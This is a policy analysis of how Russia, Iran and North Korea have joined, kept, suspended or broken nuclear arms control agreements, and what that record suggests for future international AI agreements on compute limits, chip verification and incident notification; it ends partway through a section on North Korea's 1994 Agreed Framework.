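# What the arms control record of Russia, Iran and North Korea says about future AI agreements

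## The three states, the treaties and what an AI agreement would ask of them

Russia, Iran and North Korea have each joined nuclear arms control agreements, and each has left, suspended or broken at least one. North Korea announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Iran at first complied with the 2015 deal on its nuclear programme, then began exceeding its limits in stages in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. Russia deployed a missile that a 1987 treaty forbade, suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting its long-range nuclear forces, and revoked its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests.

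Governments and researchers are discussing international agreements on AI, and many take nuclear treaties as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Anyone who uses this model also needs to account for Russia, Iran and North Korea, the states that have strained it most.

### What "revisionist" means, and who uses it of whom

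A revisionist state is one that seeks to change the international order or its own place in it. The term dates from between the two world wars, when it described countries that opposed the Treaty of Versailles, according to The Conversation. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau later contrasted "status quo" powers with states that sought to overturn the balance of power. Proponents of power transition theory, which traces major wars to the rise of dissatisfied challengers, adopted the same distinction. Some of them cite present-day France, Germany and Japan as satisfied states, according to *Suchak Patel asked*, an explainer from the Indian defence institute IDSA.

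Western analysts call Russia and Iran "revisionist" fairly freely. Chatham House (2025), the London foreign policy institute, describes Iran as a revisionist power that seeks advantage inside the liberal international order when it can and works around that order when it cannot. In a companion essay, Chatham House (2025) finds an "increasingly assertive and aggressive revisionist stance" in Moscow, whose elites present the war in Ukraine as part of a campaign for a post-Western world. North Korea is more often given the cruder label "rogue state".

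Russia and Iran direct the charge of revisionism at the United States and some of its allies. Their argument depends on what "the order" means. For Russia's foreign minister, it is the UN Charter of 1945, with its sovereign equality of states and its Security Council veto. Lavrov (2025), in *The UN Charter Should Become the Legal Foundation of a Multipolar World*, wrote that Washington accepted that settlement grudgingly and "soon sought to revise it". He counts Western conduct in Yugoslavia, Iraq and Libya among the breaches. Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi (2025), in *Full Translated Tran of the Speech Address by His Excellency Dr Araghchi*, accused "revisionist powers" of an assault on international law and named the United States and some of its allies. He cited the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal, which the Security Council had endorsed, and the attacks of June 2025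 on Iranian nuclear sites under international supervision. Lavrov had cited the same withdrawal at the United Nations six years earlier, as UN News (2019) reported. By January 2026, Lavrov was also citing the American operation to capture the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026).

Much of this is self-serving. Russia defends the Charter while annexing a neighbour's provinces, and it holds the veto it praises. The complaint about treaties is harder to dismiss. The United States left two major agreements, one with Russia and one with Iran, and *No Losers*, Perkovich's essay on the decline of arms control, notes that both countries were complying at the time. The withdrawal from the Iran agreement has had a lasting effect in Tehran. In May 2026, during talks to end Iran's war with the United States, Araghchi still named lack of trust as the biggest obstacle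 (Saaliq and Schreck, 2026, *Iran foreign minister on dealings with Trump*).

Scholars also question the word "revisionist." Kustermans, de Carvalho and Beaumont argue that whether conduct counts as revisionist depends on how one understands the international order. An analysis from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, calls the United States and Russia equally revisionist, at least over European security, though each claims to defend the status quo. The label is a convenient name here for the three governments, but it is a weak guide to what they do with treaties. Iran kept the nuclear deal in 2016 and began to exceed its limits in 2019, though its view of the international order was much the same in both years.

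### Joining, complying and being found out

Any future AI agreement raises three separate questions about each of these states: whether the state would join, whether it would comply, and whether the other parties could tell if it was complying.

A single judgment about whether a state is "trustworthy" would hide the different ways these agreements failed. Moscow joined the 1987 missile treaty and later broke it, and American intelligence detected the violation. Iran joined the 2015 nuclear deal and complied for years under close inspection, but the deal still failed because the United States left.

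The answers also affect one another. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that weak checking removes the fear of being caught and also gives a state that cannot see what its rivals are doing a reason to cheat first, in case they are already cheating. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study of historical attempts at arms control, divides the problem slightly differently, into desirability and feasibility. States are reluctant to give up a weapon that brings a decisive advantage, however well an agreement is policed. Even where they want restraint, they need a clear limit, the practical ability to keep to it, and some way of seeing that others do the same.

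### Withdrawal, suspension and violation

A state can stop honouring a treaty in several ways, with different legal and political consequences. Withdrawal means leaving under the treaty's exit clause. The United States did this in 2002 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. Suspension means no longer carrying out a treaty while remaining a party to it, as Russia did with New START in February 2023. Violation means breaking a treaty while claiming to comply, and Russia's banned missile is the standard modern example.

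In Perkovich's view, Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He considers secret violations illegitimate in themselves, but adds that they may be a sign that the military balance has shifted since the agreement was signed, and that all the parties would do well to address that shift.

Two of the cases don't fit these categories well. Iran openly exceeded the limits of the 2015 deal, and maintained that the text allowed this once the United States had reimposed sanctions. Russia revoked its ratification of a test ban that had never entered into force, but remained a signatory.

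### What the treaties required

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. All other parties forgo nuclear weapons. In exchange, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five powers commit to pursuing disarmament negotiations. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

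Safeguards check whether the non-nuclear states are keeping their half of that bargain. Each of these states declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then measure the material, verify the layout of the facilities and keep them under surveillance. The early system focused on declared sites, and Baker records that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections, which shocked governments into strengthening the rules.

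One result was the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that widens the agency's access beyond the sites a state has declared. A state that accepts it also reports on certain facilities that hold no nuclear material, and it becomes politically much easier for inspectors to look at a suspect location.

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of 2015 imposed tighter limits on Iran alone. Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent (weapons-grade material is around 90 per cent) and to keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally, and in return it received relief from sanctions. The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, from a few months to about a year. Under a procedure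 known as snapback, a single participant could restore UN sanctions, and no veto could prevent it. The JCPOA was not a treaty, but the Security Council endorsed it, and Chatham House writes that Iran was led to believe this endorsement would protect the deal.

Two other agreements bound Moscow and Washington. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Under both, the two governments told each other how many treaty-limited weapons they had and where they kept them. They checked these reports through on-site inspections and national technical means, meaning their own satellites and other remote sensors.

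The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Baker counted eight that had not done so in early 2023, and Russia revoked its ratification later that year, bringing the total to nine. A worldwide network of roughly 300 sensor stations already monitors for tests, but on-site inspections under the treaty cannot take place until it is in force.

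| State | Treaty | Year joined | What it did | Date | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | NPT | 1985 | Announced its withdrawal | January 2003 | Outside the treaty in practice and nuclear-armed; the other parties never settled whether the exit was valid |
| Iran | Additional Protocol | Signed 2003, applied provisionally from 2016 | Stopped applying it | February 2021 | Still unratified at the end of 2025 |
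| Iran | JCPOA | 2015 | Exceeded the limits in steps, after the US exit of May 2018 | From July 2019 | UN sanctions returned through snapback in September 2025; Iran and Russia reject the move as invalid |
| Russia | INF Treaty | 1987, as the Soviet Union | Developed and deployed a banned missile; Moscow denies it | US accusation public from July 2014 | Ended in August 2019, when the US withdrew |
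| Russia | New START | 2010 (in force 2011) | Suspended its participation | February 2023 | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Russia | CTBT | Signed 1996, ratified 2000 | Revoked its ratification | November 2023 | Russia remains a signatory; the treaty is not in force |

Iran is also a long-standing party to the NPT, and in November 2025 Araghchi still claimed rights under it. The United States signed the CTBT but never ratified it, and Moscow gave that imbalance as its reason for withdrawing its own ratification.

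### The kinds of AI agreement under discussion

Arms control can apply at different points in a technology's life. CNAS distinguishes regimes that block access to a technology, bans on developing or stockpiling a weapon, limits on numbers, and rules about use in war. Proposals for AI cover much the same range, and they would require quite different concessions from a state like Russia or North Korea.

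The narrowest kind of AI agreement would limit particular military uses. CNAS considers a ban on all military AI probably infeasible, because the technology is so widely available and has so many civilian applications, but it sees room for prohibiting or regulating specific uses. The usual candidate is nuclear command, the systems and procedures through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons. A rule might require that a human always make that decision. Such a rule would be simple, as CNAS finds the more successful prohibitions are, including the ban on permanently blinding lasers, and it would not restrict a state's other military uses of AI.

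Under an incident-notification agreement, a government would tell others when an AI system had caused, or nearly caused, serious harm that might spread across borders or look like an attack. A nuclear precedent is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states concluded within months of the Chernobyl disaster. Notification lets states keep their capabilities, but it obliges a government to admit failure and possibly to expose a weakness in its own forces, which CNAS identifies as a standing reason states resist transparency.

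The most demanding proposals concern compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems. A training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An international agreement could forbid runs above some total or attach conditions to them. Baker imagines a few leading countries agreeing to require advance approval from an independent safety auditor for any run above a high threshold. He also gives the example of a rule that training must stop if a model's offensive cyber abilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. Any compute threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

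Rules of this last kind raise the problem of non-party states, which have not joined the agreement and so are not bound by it. Hatz describes one response, a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and together restrict essential inputs to states that stay outside. She also records the objection that such clubs harden the division between haves and have-nots, which critics have long said of the nuclear regime. In 1946 the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to place atomic energy under international control. On one reading that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. A compute cap that froze the present ranking of AI powers would invite the same suspicion.

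### Why the limits fall on chips

Software is hard to control by treaty because anyone can copy it at almost no cost, it fits on a small drive, and a hospital and an air force may use the same code. Perkovich judges that states cannot verifiably limit even the cyber weapons that threaten nuclear command, and that at most they can agree not to attack certain targets.

Nuclear inspectors faced a comparable difficulty and solved it by tracking the material bombs are made from. Baker explains that designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple, and that the hardest step is obtaining weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. Both are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Specialised chips are the closest equivalent for AI. Training at industrial scale takes thousands of them, gathered in data centres, and inspectors can count them.

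Unlike nuclear material, chips give off no telltale radiation, and companies use them in great numbers for ordinary business. Baker's case for hardware-based rules also depends on commodity chips not providing a loophole. Counting chips helps mainly with monitoring training. A finished model can run on far less hardware than it took to train, and inspectors can't tell from a country's chip count whether its military has connected a model to its missiles.

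## Three readings of the record

Governments and scholars agree on most of the dates in this record but still disagree about why the agreements failed. In May 2026 the 190 parties to the NPT ended their review conference without an agreed text, for the third time in a row. The usual explanation was a dispute over a reference to Iran, but Wan (2026) argues in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that the draft had other shortcomings.

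The opportunism reading is that Russia, Iran and North Korea sign agreements for advantage, and cheat or leave when that serves them better. The broken-bargain reading is that they complied for as long as they received what others had promised them, and that Washington often broke its promises first. People who hold the poor-analogy reading doubt that nuclear history is much of a guide to AI, and they can accept either of the other readings of the history itself.

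### Opportunism

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) make the most systematic case for this view in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank. They examined four sets of violations: Germany's evasion of the Versailles disarmament clauses, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Iraq's obstruction of UN disarmament after 1991, and North Korea's nuclear programme. They asked the same twelve questions about each, including what the violator hoped to gain and whether it had accepted the agreement under duress.

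They conclude that authoritarian governments are more prone to break agreements because they are secretive and answer to nobody at home. Perkovich, who is far more sympathetic to arms control, accepts part of this. He thinks a state without opposition parties, independent organisations or a free press may find cheating less risky than a democracy does.

Koch and colleagues put even more weight on unequal stakes. In three of their four cases, the violator generally cared much more about breaking the agreement than the other parties cared about enforcing it. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il believed their regimes were at stake, and sought compromise only under military threat. Britain and France had tired of policing Germany by 1927. The prospect of detection did not stop Moscow from building the Krasnoyarsk radar, because Soviet leaders expected a response they could tolerate. The radar dispute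 was the only one of the four to end peacefully with the violator back in compliance. It took about a decade to resolve, and might have taken longer without Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power.

The study advises states to "verify but still don't trust", and to decide before signing how they would probably respond to a breach. It also quotes the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control is achievable only between states that do not need it, because the rivalry that makes a treaty desirable also prevents one. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, disputes this and sees the absence of trust as the reason to conclude verifiable treaties. In *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* (2025), he notes that the superpowers agreed their first substantive arms control treaty, the partial test ban of 1963, within months of the Cuban missile crisis.

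The bluntest version of the opportunism reading is in a Hoover Institution essay: "States sign agreements when they must, but break them when they wish." Written before the 2015 Iran deal was concluded, the essay forecast that weak verification would make violations easy. That forecast has held up poorly. Iran was complying when the United States left the deal, and *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) ranks the deal fourth among 31 arms control agreements for its verification provisions.

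The official version of the case appears in the report on treaty compliance that American law requires each year. The edition for 2024, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), concludes that North Korea was already violating the NPT when it announced its withdrawal in 2003. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the State Department found in an earlier edition that Russia and Iran had both failed to uphold their commitments under the treaty banning chemical weapons. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) adds American concerns about Russian conduct under the ban on biological weapons and a moratorium on nuclear tests.

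The same reports give the United States a clean record, partly because of how they define their terms. The State Department uses "violation" only for breaches of legally binding agreements, so the lawful American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty doesn't count. For political commitments such as the JCPOA, the department uses "adherence" instead of "compliance". The reports are useful for learning which governments cheat on agreements, but much less useful for learning which ones stay in them.

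Moscow rejects the State Department's compliance reports. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed one edition as "information noise" and accused Washington of hiding its own imperfect compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Critics on the American right have complained instead that the department leaves out some known Russian violations, as Dodge (2015) argued in *State Department Is Misleading Americans About Russia's Treaty Violations*.

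### The broken bargain

People who hold the broken-bargain reading start the story earlier. Russian officials usually start with the American exit from the ABM Treaty in 2002. Russia has argued that without the treaty's limits on missile defences, future American interceptors could weaken a Russian retaliatory strike, so a limit on offensive missiles no longer gives the same security. Iranian officials start with 2018, when the United States left the JCPOA.

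The table lists the main arms control agreements that the United States has left, suspended or declined to ratify since 1999. Among these, the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons.

| Agreement | What Washington did | Date | Main reason given | The other side's conduct |
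|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBT | Senate rejected ratification | October 1999 | Doubts about verifying the ban and maintaining the arsenal without tests | Russia ratified in 2000 |
| ABM Treaty | Withdrew | June 2002 | Defence against missiles from "rogue" states | Russia was complying |
| JCPOA | Left | May 2018 | President Trump wanted a stricter deal | Iran was complying |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Disowned its signature | April 2019 | Gun owners' rights and national sovereignty | Russia, Iran and North Korea never signed |
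| INF Treaty | Withdrew | August 2019 | Russia's banned missile | In violation, which Moscow denies |
| Open Skies Treaty | Withdrew | November 2020 | Russian limits on observation flights | Russia restricted some flights and denied a breach |
| CFE Treaty | Suspended | December 2023 | Russia's exit a month earlier and its war in Ukraine | Russia had already left |

Some cases on the list support the broken-bargain reading better than others. The ABM Treaty and the JCPOA are clear cases of Washington withdrawing while the other side was keeping its word. In the INF, Open Skies and CFE cases, the United States was responding, or said it was responding, to something Russia had done. The ABM withdrawal was lawful, as its defenders point out, but a lawful exit doesn't restore what the other side conceded on the assumption that both would stay.

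Western arms controllers who share part of this view tend to trace the problem to American politics. Ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate, the highest bar among democracies according to Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) in *Signed but Not Sealed*. They note that the negotiators made the JCPOA a political agreement to avoid that vote. This also allowed a later president to abandon it without asking the Senate. Perkovich doubts that a majority of elected American officials would now support any agreement that the leaders of Russia, China, Iran or North Korea would also accept. He adds that many foreign observers have concluded that the United States believes it is powerful enough to leave agreements without severe consequences.

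Russia and the United States still argue over who broke its commitments first. After New START expired in February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused Moscow of having violated the treaty for years. The Russian news outlet RBC reported his remarks in *Рубио обвинил Россию в многолетнем нарушении СНВ-III* and noted that Russia had alleged in May 2021 that the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit. In the Russian account, Washington also let the treaty's limits lapse. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China.

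The broken-bargain reading is weakest at explaining secret violations of agreements that Washington had not left. The ban on chemical weapons is the clearest example. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, more than a decade late but under international verification. Russia, in Perkovich's account, has used chemical weapons for assassinations. Anger over missile defence, which may explain why Moscow wanted more missiles, doesn't explain these killings. North Korea is similarly hard to explain if, as the State Department maintains, it was violating the NPT before it announced its exit.

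### The poor analogy

Hatz's review collects the objections to using nuclear history for AI. Kaushik stresses, as do Klyman and Piliero, that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Stewart adds that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Sepasspour says that its development is fast and uncertain. Boudreaux and colleagues note that experts do not agree on what the risks are.

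Private companies matter especially here because arms control assumes that a government controls what it promises to limit. McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that states keep nuclear weapons locked up, whereas the American military now depends on civilian firms for much of its new technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a company, unlike an army, can move to a country with looser rules. They also cite an assessment that found average compliance of just 53 per cent with the voluntary AI commitments companies made to the White House.

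The balance of power is different too. Russia negotiated nuclear treaties as one of two superpowers. In AI the leaders are the United States and China, and McNamara describes Russia as well behind, held back by sanctions and the departure of skilled workers. This weakens any direct inference from Russia's past conduct. Wan, Miars and colleagues attribute the strict verification in the US–Soviet treaties to political symmetry, because both sides had the same incentive to demand it and the same ability to provide it. Russia would not have that parity in an AI agreement, and North Korea would be even further from it. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports them, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. They see no comparable shared interest in AI yet.

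Hatz herself thinks the critics overlook much of the comparison's purpose. Scholars often use it to learn what will not work, and differences between the two technologies are as informative for that as similarities. McNamara similarly thinks the nuclear experience can still suggest ways for rivals to reduce risks step by step.

The objections also apply more strongly to some lessons than to others. Inspectors' ability to track uranium is weak evidence about whether they could track AI chips. But Tehran's belief that Washington will not keep its word would affect Iranian negotiators in talks on any subject.

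### What research on compliance adds

Political scientists have argued for decades about why states keep treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to honour what they sign, because they negotiated the terms to suit their interests and because reconsidering every obligation each time it came up would take a lot of effort. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a government's lack of capacity to do what it promised, or the time needed to make large changes. They therefore favoured clarifying the terms and helping governments comply, and thought sanctions were seldom much use.

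Arms control offers some support for this. The US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties set up commissions where the two sides could raise questions about each other's compliance. UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that these commissions resolved many technical issues, and that their solutions sometimes made it politically easier to settle more serious disputes. The commissions worked best when both sides wanted to avoid a political quarrel. Sokov regrets that the two governments failed to use the INF Treaty's commission and relied mainly on occasional meetings and public statements. He also calculates that Washington and Moscow were negotiating for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, but for only about five years between 1992 and 2025.

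However, inability to comply explains very little about these three states' records. Iran, for example, enriched uranium beyond the agreed level even though it was able to stop.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom challenged the Chayeses in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that high compliance may show only that most treaties require little of states. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deep treaties create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

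A rough inequality makes the logic clearer. A government that simply weighs costs and benefits will comply as long as

G < q × L

where G is what it would gain by breaking the agreement, q is the chance that others would catch it, and L is what it would then lose, both in penalties and in forfeited benefits. A deeper treaty raises G. Unless q or L rises as well, the treaty will fail.

The inequality also shows how close the opportunism and broken-bargain readings are, since both describe governments that weigh gains against losses. Koch and colleagues emphasise a high G, because the violators thought their survival or national greatness was at stake, and a low L, because the enforcers lost interest. Holders of the broken-bargain reading emphasise the benefits included in L. Once the other side stops delivering them, the state has less to lose by breaking the agreement, even if it wants the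 forbidden weapon no more than before. The two readings therefore lead to different remedies. If L fell because the penalties were weak, the remedy is tougher enforcement, but if it fell because the promised benefits stopped, the remedy is for Washington to make those promises harder to revoke.

For AI, the argument about depth implies that high compliance with an agreement may not show that the agreement changed anything. If governments already intend to keep a human in charge of nuclear launches, they could comply almost perfectly with a rule requiring it without changing their behaviour. The rule might still be worth having as a public standard or a first step, but compliance with it would not show whether the same governments would obey a limit on compute that made them give up something they wanted.

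Jana von Stein argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that a good compliance record may reflect which states signed more than any effect of the treaty, because the conditions that lead a state to join may also make it likely to comply. She tested this on the International Monetary Fund rule that restricts controls on current payments, and found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own once she accounted for why states had accepted it. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, using a different statistical method, that the commitment still mattered. Neither study examined arms control, where the stakes are higher.

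Von Stein's point still matters here, as the NPT shows. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so their nuclear arsenals do not violate it. North Korea did join, and it has the worst record of any party. Judging countries by treaty compliance alone therefore makes North Korea look worse than the three that never joined.

### What 128 agreements can and cannot show

A larger sample might help. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements since 1817. According to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, it first released the database in June 2024 and expanded it in June 2025. The database now covers 128 agreements in six linked datasets. In April 2026 the centre invited about 60 specialists and students to spend two days applying the data to AI governance. The findings below come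 from short articles by teams at that event. They are suggestive first results and have not had the scrutiny of journal papers.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted the 128 agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021, by how the parties check on one another. The top category gives an independent body access and lets it confirm what states report. In the next, states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. Agreements in the category below that only let parties raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight of any kind.

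The same team found that states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. This top category seems broader than its definition, since Russians and Americans inspected each other under New START without an independent body. The decline is so steep that reclassifying a few treaties would probably not remove it.

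Andersson Sundén and colleagues asked whether a treaty's design explains why some governments sign but never ratify. They compared agreements by their number of verification mechanisms, their provisions for compliance and disputes, and whether they were bilateral or multilateral. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap between signing and ratifying. Agreements with more verification had, if anything, slightly smaller gaps, so strict checks do not seem to deter governments that have already signed from ratifying. The result leaves out governments that disliked the checks too much to sign at all, and North Korea is a likely example.

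The Uppsala data describe how governments wrote their agreements, not how often they kept them. The choice of cases is most misleading about compliance, because a list of the agreements that Russia, Iran and North Korea are notorious for breaking or leaving omits the ones they kept. Moscow has kept some arms control agreements, or kept them for a long time. Russia completed the reductions required by START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, by 2001, and had met New START's limits by 2018. Two agreements from the late 1980s, on advance notice of missile launches and of major strategic exercises, were still in force in 2025, two years after Moscow suspended New START. These lesser-known agreements may be the better precedent for notifying other governments of AI incidents.

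Koch and colleagues concede that their sample might look skewed, since every case is a violation. They reply that agreements nobody ever violated are very rare. That may be so, but their reply treats every breach as equally serious. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building one radar, which it later gave up, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew.

The choice of cases can also make these states look better than they were. Wan, Miars and colleagues score the verification of agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. The four highest-scoring agreements are START I (59), New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the JCPOA (49), three of which are among the famous failures. The convention banning biological weapons scores 19. Outsiders can see a breach of a closely inspected treaty, whereas the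 Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme for years after signing the ban. Some of the apparent difference between good and bad treaties therefore reflects how easily outsiders could observe breaches.

Three governments are also too few to support firm conclusions. All three are authoritarian, are adversaries of the United States and have lived under American sanctions, so these cases alone cannot show whether the form of government, the hostility or the sanctions explains their record. Weimar Germany evaded the Versailles limits while it was a democracy, and most of the authoritarian states in the NPT have never tried to build a nuclear weapon. Policy also changes with leaders, as it did under Gorbachev.

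### Where the readings part

Because the sample is small, the argument depends mostly on the details of each case, especially the order of events. The opportunism reading is stronger if a government began to cheat while it was still receiving the promised benefits, and the broken-bargain reading is stronger if it kept to the limits until the benefits stopped. For North Korea, the relevant evidence is what the country was doing before 2003 and whether the United States was keeping its own side of their agreements at the time. For Iran, it is what happened in the year between the American exit and Tehran's first breach.

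Whether a government hid a violation is also evidence of its motive. A government that wants to bargain has reason to exceed a limit openly and in stages, so that the other side can see the pressure and respond, while one that wants the weapon has reason to hide it. Iran's steps after 2019 were open and gradual, but Russia concealed its banned missile, which suggests that no single reading will fit all three states.

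The two camps also disagree about what would bring a state back into compliance. Koch and colleagues think the threat of military action may be the most effective inducement when compliance is hard to secure. If the broken-bargain reading is right, restoring the lost benefits should work at least as well, as long as the offer is credible. The cases include attempts at both.

The poor-analogy reading depends instead on why agreements failed. A failure caused by some physical feature of missiles or uranium is little guide to AI agreements. But if an agreement failed because one side doubted that the other's next government would honour it, an AI agreement would be open to the same doubt from the day it was signed.

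## North Korea: can a state take a treaty's benefits and then leave?

North Korea only partly fits the common complaint that a state can acquire nuclear technology as an NPT member in good standing and then leave with it, although it is the usual example. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the reactor that later supplied North Korea's plutonium was a domestic project begun in 1979, at a complex it had set up with Soviet help decades earlier. North Korea joined the treaty on 12 December 1985. Its main inducement was a Soviet promise of nuclear power stations, which Moscow never delivered.

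Treaty membership gave North Korea time. The treaty allows a new party 18 months from the start of negotiations to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea took more than six years. The IAEA caused some of the delay by sending the wrong model agreement. North Korea then held out until the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea, a withdrawal that President George H. W. Bush ordered in 1991. The safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992. By then the reactor at Yongbyon, north of the capital, had been running for six years without inspection, and a plant to separate plutonium from its spent fuel was nearly finished.

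### What the samples showed

At first North Korea promised complete openness. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the country's foreign minister told a delegation from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, that the IAEA would "be able to see anything it likes". In its initial declaration in May 1992, North Korea acknowledged separating a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, in a single operation in 1990.

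Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste left over from separating it. Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, and the proportions depend on how long the fuel was in the core. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes any americium that has already formed, so a laboratory can use the amount that has formed since to estimate the date of separation. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 turns into americium in the first year and nearly 14 per cent within three years. If all the separation took place in 1990, every sample should date from that year.

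By July 1992, two months after inspections began, the IAEA had found inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration. The agency explained in its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) that the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and that the plutonium and the waste did not match each other. Analysts concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The samples could not show how much it had left out of its declaration, so the agency could say only that the missing amount might be "grams or kilograms", and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb.

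Samples of the waste could have narrowed the range. American satellite images showed two structures of the kind used to store nuclear waste, and North Korea had planted trees and used other camouflage to disguise them, according to an account published by the United Nations. IAEA officials saw only the visible part of one building in September 1992 and later learned that it had a lower floor. At talks that winter, the North Koreans told the IAEA that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal". They also objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that military sites were not exempt from inspection.

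On 9 February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allows when routine visits and a state's own explanations are not enough. North Korea refused. It cited the resumption of Team Spirit, a large American and South Korean military exercise, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the matter to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no penalty. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

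The best remaining evidence of how much plutonium North Korea had removed was in the reactor. If the fuel rods were the original ones, North Korea could not have removed much, and inspectors could have checked this by measuring selected rods. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the core so hastily that inspectors could not make those measurements. The IAEA had shown that North Korea's declaration was false, but it could not force a government to hand over the evidence needed to work out the true amount.

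### The 1994 bargain

In the summer of 1994, the United States drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon. A visit to Pyongyang by former president Jimmy Carter defused the crisis, and on 21 October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its reactors and eventually dismantle them. In return, it would receive two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, and fuel oil until the first of these was finished. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, was to build the new reactors.

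| Promise | Who made it | Position in late 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze three reactors (two of them unfinished), the separation plant and the fuel plant | North Korea | Kept until December 2002, with IAEA inspectors permanently at Yongbyon |
| Store the fuel unloaded in 1994 without extracting its plutonium | North Korea | Kept; about 8,000 rods remained in sealed storage |
| Settle the IAEA's questions about past plutonium before key reactor parts arrived | North Korea | No progress after 17 rounds of technical talks |
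| Take steps to carry out a 1992 accord with South Korea that banned enrichment plants | North Korea | Washington accused it of a secret enrichment programme |
| Two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | United States, through KEDO | First concrete poured in August 2002 |
| 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year | United States, through KEDO | Delivered, often late; KEDO stopped shipments from December 2002 |
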